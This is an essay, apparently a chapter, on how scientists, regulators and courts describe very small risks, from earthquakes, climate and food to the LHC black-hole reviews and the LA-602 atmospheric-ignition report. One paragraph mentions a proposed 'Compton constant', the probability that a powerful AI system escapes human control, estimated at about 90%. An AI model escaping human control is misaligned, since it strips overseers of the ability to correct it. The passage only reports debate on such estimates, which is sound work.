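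Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, also wanted governments to standardise their alerts and tie them to probability thresholds, which they should set by weighing costs against benefits. In its simplest form, this means acting when

probability > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent.

If closing an old building for a few days costs €100,000 and would prevent a €50 million loss in a collapse, closing it is worthwhile once the chance of a collapse in those days exceeds 1 in 500. For a family, spending an evening outdoors in mild weather is only a small inconvenience, so the threshold could be far lower. Publishing the probability would let the owner and the family each make their own choice, which officials take away by saying "no danger". Jordan and colleagues also count less tangible benefits, such as psychological preparedness.

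California had a case similar to L'Aquila's in September 2016, when a swarm of small earthquakes began near the southern end of the San Andreas fault. Officials told the public that the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more on that part of the fault was between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 100 for the following week, compared with about 1 in 6,000 in an ordinary week. The city of San Bernardino closed its city hall, which engineers thought might not survive a strong shock. Most Californians carried on as usual, and no large earthquake came. The US Geological Survey now publishes forecasts after most American earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, giving the chance of further shocks over the next day, week, month and year. For very unlikely shocks, it gives an upper bound on the risk, "less than 1%", instead of zero.

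On 14 April 2016 a magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto, in south-western Japan. The next day the Japan Meteorological Agency put the chance of a strong aftershock within three days at 20%. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake followed on 16 April and killed most of the disaster's victims. A government committee concluded that people take a figure like 20% as reassurance, because it sounds low in everyday life. Engelen worried about the opposite problem, that a small probability would sound too big. The committee advised the agency to compare the danger with normal times instead of giving such a figure, and to stop saying "aftershock", because the word suggests the worst is over.

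In August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory about a possible great earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, using a procedure it had prepared years before. Officials put the chance at about one in several hundred for the coming week, a few times higher than usual. They asked people to check their supplies and escape routes but did not ask them to evacuate. The prime minister cancelled a foreign trip and some beaches closed. No great earthquake struck that week, and the government ended the advisory.

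Italy has followed only part of the advice its government requested from the commission. Its geophysics institute built a system that calculates weekly probabilities for the whole country, but as of 2024 it was sending them to the Civil Protection Department, not to the public. The government therefore still controls the numbers, even though the courts had faulted an official of that department for what he told the public.

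### What "exceptionally unlikely" can hide

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has given its hundreds of authors a fixed vocabulary since the early 2000s so that they mean the same thing by the same word. "Virtually certain" means a probability of 99 to 100%. The terms for low probabilities are "unlikely" (0 to 33%), "very unlikely" (0 to 10%), "extremely unlikely" (0 to 5%), and "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1%).

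The panel used the last of these in its 2013 report, which judged it exceptionally unlikely that either the Greenland or the West Antarctic ice sheet would almost completely disintegrate before 2100. That is roughly what governments need to know to plan coastal defences this century, because a few per cent more or less would matter to them but the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million probably would not.

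The panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", includes both a 1% chance and a chance of one in a billion, which is ten million times smaller. For a collider, that difference matters a great deal. With about 8 billion people alive today, a 1% chance of killing everyone gives 80 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in a billion gives eight. If CERN had used the panel's vocabulary in 2008, it could truthfully have said that the LHC was "exceptionally unlikely" to destroy the Earth, but readers could not have told from the phrase which of these risks it meant.

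More categories below 1% would help only if scientists could tell which one was right. IPCC assessments often rely on expert judgement, and experts who can distinguish 1% from 10% may have no basis for distinguishing 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻¹². The IPCC's vocabulary stops at 1% partly because the evidence is usually too weak to distinguish between smaller probabilities.

The panel therefore also asks authors to judge their confidence in a finding, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The ice-sheet finding carried "high confidence", for example. The panel took some time to apply this consistently. Its 2007 report contained a baseless statement that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035, and an outside review in 2010 found that authors had attached high confidence to some statements with little evidence. The panel revised its guidance that year.

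Readers also apply fixed definitions less reliably than authors do. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports. Even with the definitions in front of them, participants took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numbers in the sentences helped. If a physicist defined "negligible" in an appendix, readers would probably misinterpret it in the same way.

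The panel does allow its authors to state a finding as fact, without any term for likelihood or confidence, when the evidence is overwhelming. In 2021 they wrote that it was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. So the rules for climate scientists would have allowed Engelen to give a plain "no" if a report's authors and reviewers had agreed that the evidence justified it.

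### When food scientists may simply say "safe"

Shoppers want to know whether food is safe, and European law often requires a yes or a no. The European Union (EU) set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after BSE and other scandals damaged confidence in food regulation. The EU separated the scientists who assess a risk from the officials who decide what to do about it, because in Britain the agriculture ministry had been responsible for both farmers and consumers.

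EFSA's principles require its scientists to consider uncertainty in every assessment and say where it comes from and how it affects the conclusion. In 2019, EFSA added guidance on explaining this uncertainty to the public. The guidance covers eight ways for scientists to express what they know, including a range, a probability, and a statement that the assessment is inconclusive. Another is the "unqualified conclusion", which mentions no uncertainty.

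EFSA's communicators follow a checklist. If the law or the officials who asked the question require an unqualified conclusion, they give one. Otherwise, what they say depends on how the scientists assessed the risk. For many chemicals, the scientists follow a standard procedure with a built-in margin for error. They find the highest daily dose that does no harm to laboratory animals and typically divide it by 100, allowing a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than animals and another ten because some people are more sensitive than others. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5. EFSA tells its communicators to report the conclusion and say that the procedure takes account of the standard uncertainties, unless something unusual has come up, in which case they have to say so.

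When EFSA calls a substance "safe" without qualification, it means that the substance has passed a known test, not necessarily that the risk is zero. EFSA's staff can explain the test to anyone who asks. No such test exists for a new collider, because almost every uncertainty about a hypothetical strangelet is unusual.

The authority's rules can also lead it to reject a substance outright. In 2021 it assessed titanium dioxide, a white colouring used in sweets, sauces and chewing gum. Its scientists could not rule out that particles of the colouring damage DNA, so they could not set a safe daily amount and concluded that they could no longer consider it safe as an additive. The European Union banned it from food the next year. British and Canadian regulators looked at much the same evidence and were not convinced of the danger. The European scientists had found no proof of harm, but European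 law requires evidence that an additive is safe, and removing a colouring from food does little harm.

"Not ruled out" thus had a definite legal consequence for titanium dioxide, but none that parents could identify on the CDC's page about vaccines. It would be reckless to apply the additive rule to a vaccine, because going without the vaccine also puts children at risk. A collider falls between the two cases, since nobody would die for lack of one, but the knowledge it provides is worth more than whiter food.

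EFSA's advice on unqualified conclusions has less science behind it than most of its guidance. EFSA drew six of its eight ways of expressing uncertainty from published research and tested the resulting advice on real assessments. It did not find the unqualified conclusion in that research, and it acknowledges that some of its guidance rests on judgement.

### The German courts and "practical reason"

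In 1972 German authorities granted a first permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium, at Kalkar. A farmer who lived within a mile of the site sued. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court held that the law allowed a reactor even if nobody could exclude future damage "with absolute certainty". But the probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the consequences would be, the lower it had to be.

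The judges did not say how low. They drew the line at what they called practical reason: once experts consider a disaster practically excluded, citizens have to bear the remaining doubt. Parliament had to decide whether Germany should use nuclear power at all, and the authorities had to judge the risk of each reactor and update their judgement as knowledge improved. The court would not replace their assessment with its own. (The Kalkar reactor never went into operation, and the site is now an amusement park.)

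The German Federal Constitutional Court returned to this standard in *2 BvR 2502/08* (2010), when the woman from Zurich asked it to restrain CERN. The judges accepted that she did not have to wait for the ordinary courts to finish, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before then. They noted that she would lose her rights permanently if her fear came true, and repeated that the required probability falls as the possible harm grows. Kent's limits apply the same principle with numbers.

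The judges then explained why Kalkar did not help the woman. The 1978 dispute was about whether engineers could contain a reactor's radioactivity, which everybody agreed was deadly, whereas the LHC dispute was about whether the danger existed. They said that someone who alleges a new danger must first give a coherent account of it, even if the alleged harm is the destruction of the Earth. The woman had relied on extra assumptions involving an "atto-quasar" and superfluidity, which by her own account nobody had published or even worked out in outline. The judges feared that if this was enough, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a disaster to suit it.

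The German Federal Constitutional Court wrote that the government may rely on well-tested scientific knowledge, although such knowledge is only ever the latest state of "possible error" that nobody has yet refuted. This describes a safety argument more candidly than most of CERN's own descriptions do. The court checked whether the government had considered the evidence responsibly. It did not itself examine the evidence on black holes, or decide whether Germany would have had a duty to act against an international organisation.

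A critic could reply that the test favours the experts whose work is in question, because an outsider has to argue at a professional level about physics that only a few hundred people fully understand, and most of them hope the experiment will go ahead. Johnson has proposed ways for judges to examine such a case without settling the physics. The German judges could answer that this woman's case would have failed under almost any test.

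English-language reports made the result sound firmer. The ruling says that, according to the prevailing scientific opinion, the experiments present no danger. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* changed "prevailing" to "overwhelming". In 2012 another German court rejected a similar claim, and Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* used Google's translation, in which a hazard was "impossible" according to the state of science. The German word was probably *ausgeschlossen*, which usually means "excluded" or "ruled out". The constitutional court had used it too. If so, the machine translation turned a statement about evidence into one about nature, much as CERN's spokesmen had done.

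### Comparing the rules

| Field | May scientists or officials say "zero" or a flat "no"? | Who sets the threshold? | When did they fix the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Yes, below a limit that depends on size | Astronomers, through their international union | 1999, after the 1998 alarm; new wording in 2004–05 |
| Earthquakes | No, because there is always a background chance | Ideally governments, by weighing costs and benefits | Advice in 2009–11, after L'Aquila |
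| Climate | Yes, as a statement of fact when evidence is overwhelming | The panel, for its own authors | Early 2000s; revised in 2010 after criticism |
| Food in the EU | Yes, if the law requires it or a standard procedure supports it | Lawmakers and officials, with scientists designing the tests | 2018–19, long after BSE |
| German courts | Yes, in the sense of "practically excluded" | Parliament and government, with limited review by judges | 1978, thirty years before the LHC |

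Most of these fields let people give a flat answer such as "zero" or "safe", which supports Engelen. Scientists who talk to the public every week have evidently found that they need a word for a risk too small to bother with. But Binzel's zero has a published limit, and EFSA follows a procedure to decide what it calls "safe". When Engelen's colleagues said "zero", the public had no way to find out how small a chance had to be for them to call it that.

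Scientists set thresholds themselves when these only determine how to describe a finding, as the Torino levels and the IPCC's terms do. When a threshold determines what risk other people have to accept, a government or parliament usually sets it. Physicists who say "the probability is zero" are describing what they believe, but they also imply that nobody else has anything to decide. Under the German rule, CERN's member governments would have had to decide whether people should accept the risk, and answer for that decision.

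Almost all these rules were adopted after the scare that prompted them, but they were in place for the next one. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared, astronomers already had a vocabulary for describing the risk to reporters, and nobody could accuse them of choosing the limit below which a risk counts as zero to suit that asteroid. Collider physicists had their own scare at Brookhaven in 1999, and the following year Kent proposed agreeing on limits in advance. Eight years later CERN still had no published limit, and its officials had only an instruction about what to say.

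Physicists would have found it harder than the others to write such a rule. Astronomers find thousands of asteroids a year and can check whether their predictions were right. Seismologists can collect a thousand forecasts of 1% and check whether about ten came true. Nobody can test a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of the world ending this way, so a limit for colliders would also have to specify how independent experts should check the safety argument and how many separate arguments they should require before anyone says "no".

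## Whether scientists with a stake can vouch for safety

At Brookhaven and CERN, most of the physicists who knew enough to judge the danger also wanted the experiments to run, so few independent experts could check the safety arguments. Critics think this makes the physicists' assurances less trustworthy. Defenders answer that the physicists would also die if they were wrong about black holes, and that nobody else can do the work.

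### Who sat on the panels

None of the four physicists who reviewed RHIC in 1999 worked at Brookhaven National Laboratory, but its director had chosen them, and one, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the new collider. Their chair, Robert Jaffe, announced that there were "no credible mechanisms for catastrophic scenarios at RHIC" in the laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999).

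CERN's first safety group was more independent than its second. According to Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, all but one of the members of the 2003 group came from outside the laboratory. The second group, set up in 2007, consisted mostly of CERN's own theorists. Cartlidge counts one outsider among its five members, while Johnson counts none. They probably disagree about Igor Tkachev, who was working in CERN's theory division but had a permanent post in Moscow. Another member, Mangano, had co-written the black-hole study on which the group relied, so he was partly judging his own work. His co-author, Giddings, worked in California, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting position.

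CERN's spokesman, Gillies, told Cartlidge that the safety analyses had been rigorously reviewed. The Scientific Policy Committee consisted of scientists from outside CERN, other physicists had reviewed the 2008 study before publication, and representatives of the 20 member states had to endorse everything the laboratory did. These were real checks, but the people who made them all had an interest in the result. The committee normally advised CERN on its research programme, and the member states had helped pay for a €6.3 billion machine that was almost ready to start.

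However, the more independent group did not produce the better argument. The outsiders' 2003 argument relied on black holes evaporating, while Mangano and Giddings found the evidence from white dwarfs. At the 2010 San Diego conference where Dacey questioned him, Ellis said that colleagues had taken "months" out of their research for the safety work. People with a stake in an experiment have a reason to spend months defending it that outsiders may lack.

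Reviewers can also miss errors without being biased. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because of a design defect. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built it, said his staff were "dumbfounded" to have missed "some very simple balance of forces". The defect had also passed four engineering reviews. Everyone involved wanted the magnets to work, so they had good reason to find it. Safety reviewers who want a collider to run can overlook errors in the same way, and they also have less reason to keep looking once they have the answer they want.

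### "A foregone conclusion"

Cartlidge asked Ellis whether the safety reviews were just a curiosity. "Correct," Ellis answered. "There is no scientific motivation for these reviews." He called them "a foregone conclusion", but added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid. He explained that physicists could learn something from working out why each new speculation was harmless, but "it always comes back to the cosmic-ray argument".

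Johnson wrote that the remark seemed to confirm that CERN's safety research lacked detachment. He put Ellis's reason in a footnote, but it deserves more attention. A patent examiner who receives plans for a perpetual-motion machine knows even before finding the flaw that it will not work, and nobody would call the examiner biased. If the events in an experiment have already happened many times in nature without catastrophe, a physicist can be just as confident that the next doomsday theory will fail.

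But in 2007 the cosmic-ray argument still had the gap about slow, neutral black holes. Giddings and Mangano closed it only by finding suitable white dwarfs, and they might have found none. Only someone who already trusted that the gap would close could have considered the conclusion foregone. A safety review is supposed to test that trust, even though it turned out to be justified.

Kent had used the same phrase years earlier. In the 2002 revision of *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he warned scientists against assuming that every interesting experiment must go ahead and then treating each risk analysis as "an exercise in justifying this foregone conclusion". In the same paper, he thanked Ellis for suggesting questions and CERN for financial support. So the best-known scientific critic of these safety reports had a tie to CERN himself, but he still criticized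 CERN's theorists by name.

### What the bomb's designers wrote in secret

During the Second World War, scientists with an even larger stake had considered whether their work could end the world. In 1942 about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley to discuss atomic bombs when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If an explosion made the air hot enough, each reaction might set off others until the whole atmosphere had burned.

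*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes the full text of a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who was there, described the scene. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, got "quite excited" and went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Asked whether he had thought about the danger while watching the first test in July 1945, Bethe said no, he was worried that the bomb would fizzle, because he had helped design the part that started the chain reaction.

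Teller had meanwhile put another physicist, Emil Konopinski, on the problem. In August 1946 Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave their answer in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, known as LA-602. Five atomic bombs had exploded by then without igniting the atmosphere, so the report dealt mainly with much bigger bombs, including the hydrogen bomb that Teller wanted to build.

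A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore compared the energy that nitrogen would release in very hot air with the energy that the air's electrons would radiate away:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained.

If this number is above 1, the burning dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the scientists deliberately overestimated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, however slowly they were moving. They also used a high estimate of the energy released by each reaction.

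Even then, the air lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. But the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. The paper called this the "only disquieting feature" of the result, since a factor of 1.6 leaves little room for error.

They then asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. In a small ball of hot air, the fragments from each reaction would escape before heating the air, so the ball had to be roughly a hundred metres across. Heating it would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Nagasaki bomb had fissioned about one kilogram. A hydrogen bomb might heat the air more efficiently because it would lose less energy as radiation. But in a ball that large, the escaping light would strike hot electrons and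 carry off still more energy. This effect is called Compton scattering, after the same Arthur Compton, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering it. They calculated that it would stop a spreading reaction within a few hundred metres.

They also wrote that there remained a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some less simple way that their calculation did not cover. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and radioactivity. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen to keep burning, but that further work was "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked good measurements.

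In 1979 two other physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, did some of that work. They showed that neither the air nor the sea can sustain such a reaction. The oceans could ignite only if they held twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do now and a 20-million-megaton bomb set them off.

### Compton's number

LA-602 contains no probability of disaster. The figure that Kent could not trace to any calculation comes from Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck for *American Weekly*. Buck quoted him as saying that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. Kent gives Compton's limit on that risk as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

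Bethe explained the figure differently at different times. In the 1970s, after an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the story, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 1991 he said Compton had never seen the calculations, and that the old fear was still "spooking in his mind" when he gave the interview. In 2000, Kent reports, Bethe thought Compton had probably made the number up. Kent believes Compton did say something like it, because Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity.

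Compton's number has nevertheless become a model. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had worked with Bostrom on accelerator disasters twenty years earlier, proposed that companies building artificial intelligence calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful system would escape human control. His own figure was about 90%. In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued that such figures are too unreliable to guide policy because forecasters have no similar past cases or tested theory to base them on. The same objection makes Compton's number an awkward precedent, although the physicists who studied the atmosphere did at least have a theory.

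### Whether secrecy makes scientists more candid

In *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, compared the secret report with the public one that Brookhaven's committee wrote half a century later. He thought that modern scientists could no longer end a report as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had. If they admit "a single particle of uncertain danger", he argued, their field will lose its funding, because scientists have already lost once people start weighing scientific progress against the end of the world. He concluded that only a classified project, with a report written for scientists and kept from the public for fifty years, would produce a fair assessment.

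Physicists had some reason to regret speaking openly. One reader of the essay cited a remark that Wilczek had to join Brookhaven's committee "to pay the wages of his sin", meaning his letter about strangelets. *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators* reports that the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs to scientists, put two physicists on his list after they mentioned Berkeley's old safety review in *Physics Today* in 1993.

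The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Readers quoted the essay as saying that LA-602 left open a "distinct possibility" of another mode of burning. LA-602 actually reads "distant probability", which is much more reassuring. Teller, who co-wrote the report, was also not always so careful, even in private. In October 1945 he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere.

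Scientists were no more candid with the public in the 1940s. In December 1945 a letter in TIME's *Letters, Dec. 24, 1945* (1945), under the heading "Fermi Says Scientists Are Sane", assured readers that there was "no known or foreseeable way" of starting a disastrous chain reaction and called a report that Fermi had bet on worldwide disaster "completely false". Bethe later recalled that Fermi had offered bets on whether the test would set the atmosphere on fire, as a joke to relieve the tension. Both accounts could be true, since Fermi could have offered bets without betting on disaster himself, but readers of the letter would have had little reason to suspect that he had joked about it. The contrast Yudkowsky noticed may therefore be between secret and public writing rather than between the 1940s and today.

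Several readers doubted that secrecy explained why LA-602 admitted a remaining risk. One suggested that Teller and his colleagues were free to mention it because the military would pay for their work anyway, whereas the physicists at RHIC had no such assurance. Another thought the world was lucky that Teller and his colleagues had not been committed to the bomb tests, unlike particle physicists who had spent years getting an accelerator built. But Teller wanted the hydrogen bomb more than almost anyone. He still raised the alarm and signed a report that admitted doubt about a weapon he hoped to build, which shows that a stake in the result does not always prevent candour.

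Jaffe and colleagues were also able to admit some doubt publicly in the revised version of their RHIC review, and RHIC kept its funding. Kent's objections had prompted the revision, and he could not have made them if the first version had been secret. Calogero likewise credited the progress on strangelets to the American and CERN groups' open criticism of each other's work.

Secret research would still require the public to accept a risk. One reader, Tyrrell, pointed out that voters would have to pay for it knowing that it might endanger the world but not how. Tyrrell argued that it would be easier to persuade them to accept a small risk openly, as they already do with cars. Others thought this underestimated how badly the public and the press react to any admitted danger. Yudkowsky himself complained in the discussion that opponents of technology use careful analysis of a risk as a first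 step towards a ban, which makes scientists reluctant to begin such an analysis.

In 1946, when the American navy was preparing to explode an atomic bomb under water, the physicist and Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked "exceedingly weak". He was afraid that if the weakness of the safety argument was hidden, people would later learn of it and turn against science as a whole, though he did not really expect the sea to explode.

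### Opposing teams and early reviews

Calogero proposed having two groups of competent experts examine the risk. A blue team would assess the danger as objectively as it could, while a red team would try to prove that the experiment was dangerous, using only sound science. The two teams would then compare and debate their findings before anyone made a decision. He understood that something similar already happens with nuclear power stations, where the builders organize one team and the licensing authority organizes the other. He considered all the published assessments of RHIC to be blue-team work.

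Kent's criticism of the RHIC report gives some idea of what a red team can achieve. But Kent and Plaga were both volunteers, and Giddings and Mangano only partly answered Plaga's points about black holes. With an official red team, someone would have had to answer every point or explain why it did not matter.

Someone would still have to decide which team had won. A red team can always make a collider look dangerous by assuming stranger physics, and Calogero expected the blue team to object when the assumptions became too far-fetched. The arrangement would also invite bad headlines, since a newspaper could truthfully report that scientists working for CERN had argued that its machine might destroy the Earth. If Yudkowsky is right about funding, few laboratories would volunteer. They could reduce the damage from such headlines by publishing both teams' findings in one document, with the reply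 next to each objection.

Kent wanted disinterested experts to assess an experiment before anyone built it, using limits agreed in advance. They would replace the panels that laboratories assemble when the press becomes interested. Calogero also wanted the assessment done early, before a laboratory has spent so much that cancelling the machine would cause a scandal even if there were good reasons to cancel it.

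An early review of the LHC would have missed the danger that later worried people most. CERN was already building the collider in 2001, when theorists first argued that it might make black holes. Reviewers would therefore have to reassess the risk whenever the physics changed, even after the money was spent. A laboratory's supporters could still adjust the risk estimate if the limit on acceptable risk were fixed in advance, so the limit is useful only if the estimators are reasonably independent.

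### What a judge could look at

Johnson proposed that courts examine the scientists behind a safety case as well as the physics. A judge cannot check a calculation about white dwarfs, but can ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes in applying it, whether they were too credulous or careless, and whether they were biased or under someone's influence. Cartlidge explains that this would include looking for groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a group want agreement so much that they stop thinking critically. It would also include asking how many years and how much money the reviewers' colleagues had invested in the machine.

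Ellis disliked the article, which he said read like "the prosecution in a Perry Mason trial", and he pointed out a mistake in it. Johnson had written that physicists hoped the LHC would create particles that had not existed since the Big Bang, but the cosmic-ray argument depends on nature making the same particles all the time. Johnson had cited *Science in School* for this claim, a magazine published by a group of European laboratories that includes CERN. A judge who followed Johnson's advice might have noticed that physicists' own publicity had exaggerated how new the collisions were.

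Don Lincoln, a Fermilab physicist who also worked on one of the LHC's experiments, objected more broadly that American courts let two sides argue as if they were equals, which can give a claim more weight than the science supports. He would hate to see a project's fate depend on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact". Ellis did not see how a court could avoid asking whether the science was right.

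The signs that Johnson wants judges to look for are present at almost every large experiment, safe or not, because physicists everywhere work closely together, spend years on their machines and hope to use them. Finding these signs at CERN would justify an outside review of the safety case, but it is a poor reason to stop the collider because the signs do not show whether black holes are dangerous. By 2010 no court had got far enough to do either. A judge in Hawaii decided that American funding did not give the court enough authority over the LHC, and the Swiss courts dismissed a case because CERN's treaties make it immune from legal action. Judges had also dismissed Wagner's earlier suits against RHIC on procedural grounds.

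### When nearly everyone is connected

All these proposals need competent outsiders, and Johnson himself explains why they are hard to find. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. The anthropologist Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists, found a tight community whose members want to know each other well if they don't already. Excluding everyone with a friend at CERN might leave nobody competent. Calogero admitted that the best experts on an experiment are often the people most eager to see its results.

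Physicists can fairly reply that they have the same stake in the Earth's survival as everyone else. Nobody at CERN would have switched on a machine they expected to kill their children. This is good evidence that they believed what they said, but sincere people can be wrong, as John Gummer was when he offered his daughter a burger, presumably believing that beef was safe.

The shortage of outsiders is less severe than it first appears, because particle physics is only part of a safety argument. Kent, a quantum theorist, Calogero, a mathematical physicist, and Ord, a philosopher, could all find faults in how the safety reports handled risk without expertise in collider design. The evidence from white dwarfs depends on the age, mass and magnetic fields of certain stars, which astronomers who have never worked with CERN can check. Hardly anyone outside particle physics could have judged the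 earlier argument that black holes evaporate. A laboratory that cannot find disinterested particle physicists can still look for arguments that people in other fields can test, and ask them to do so.
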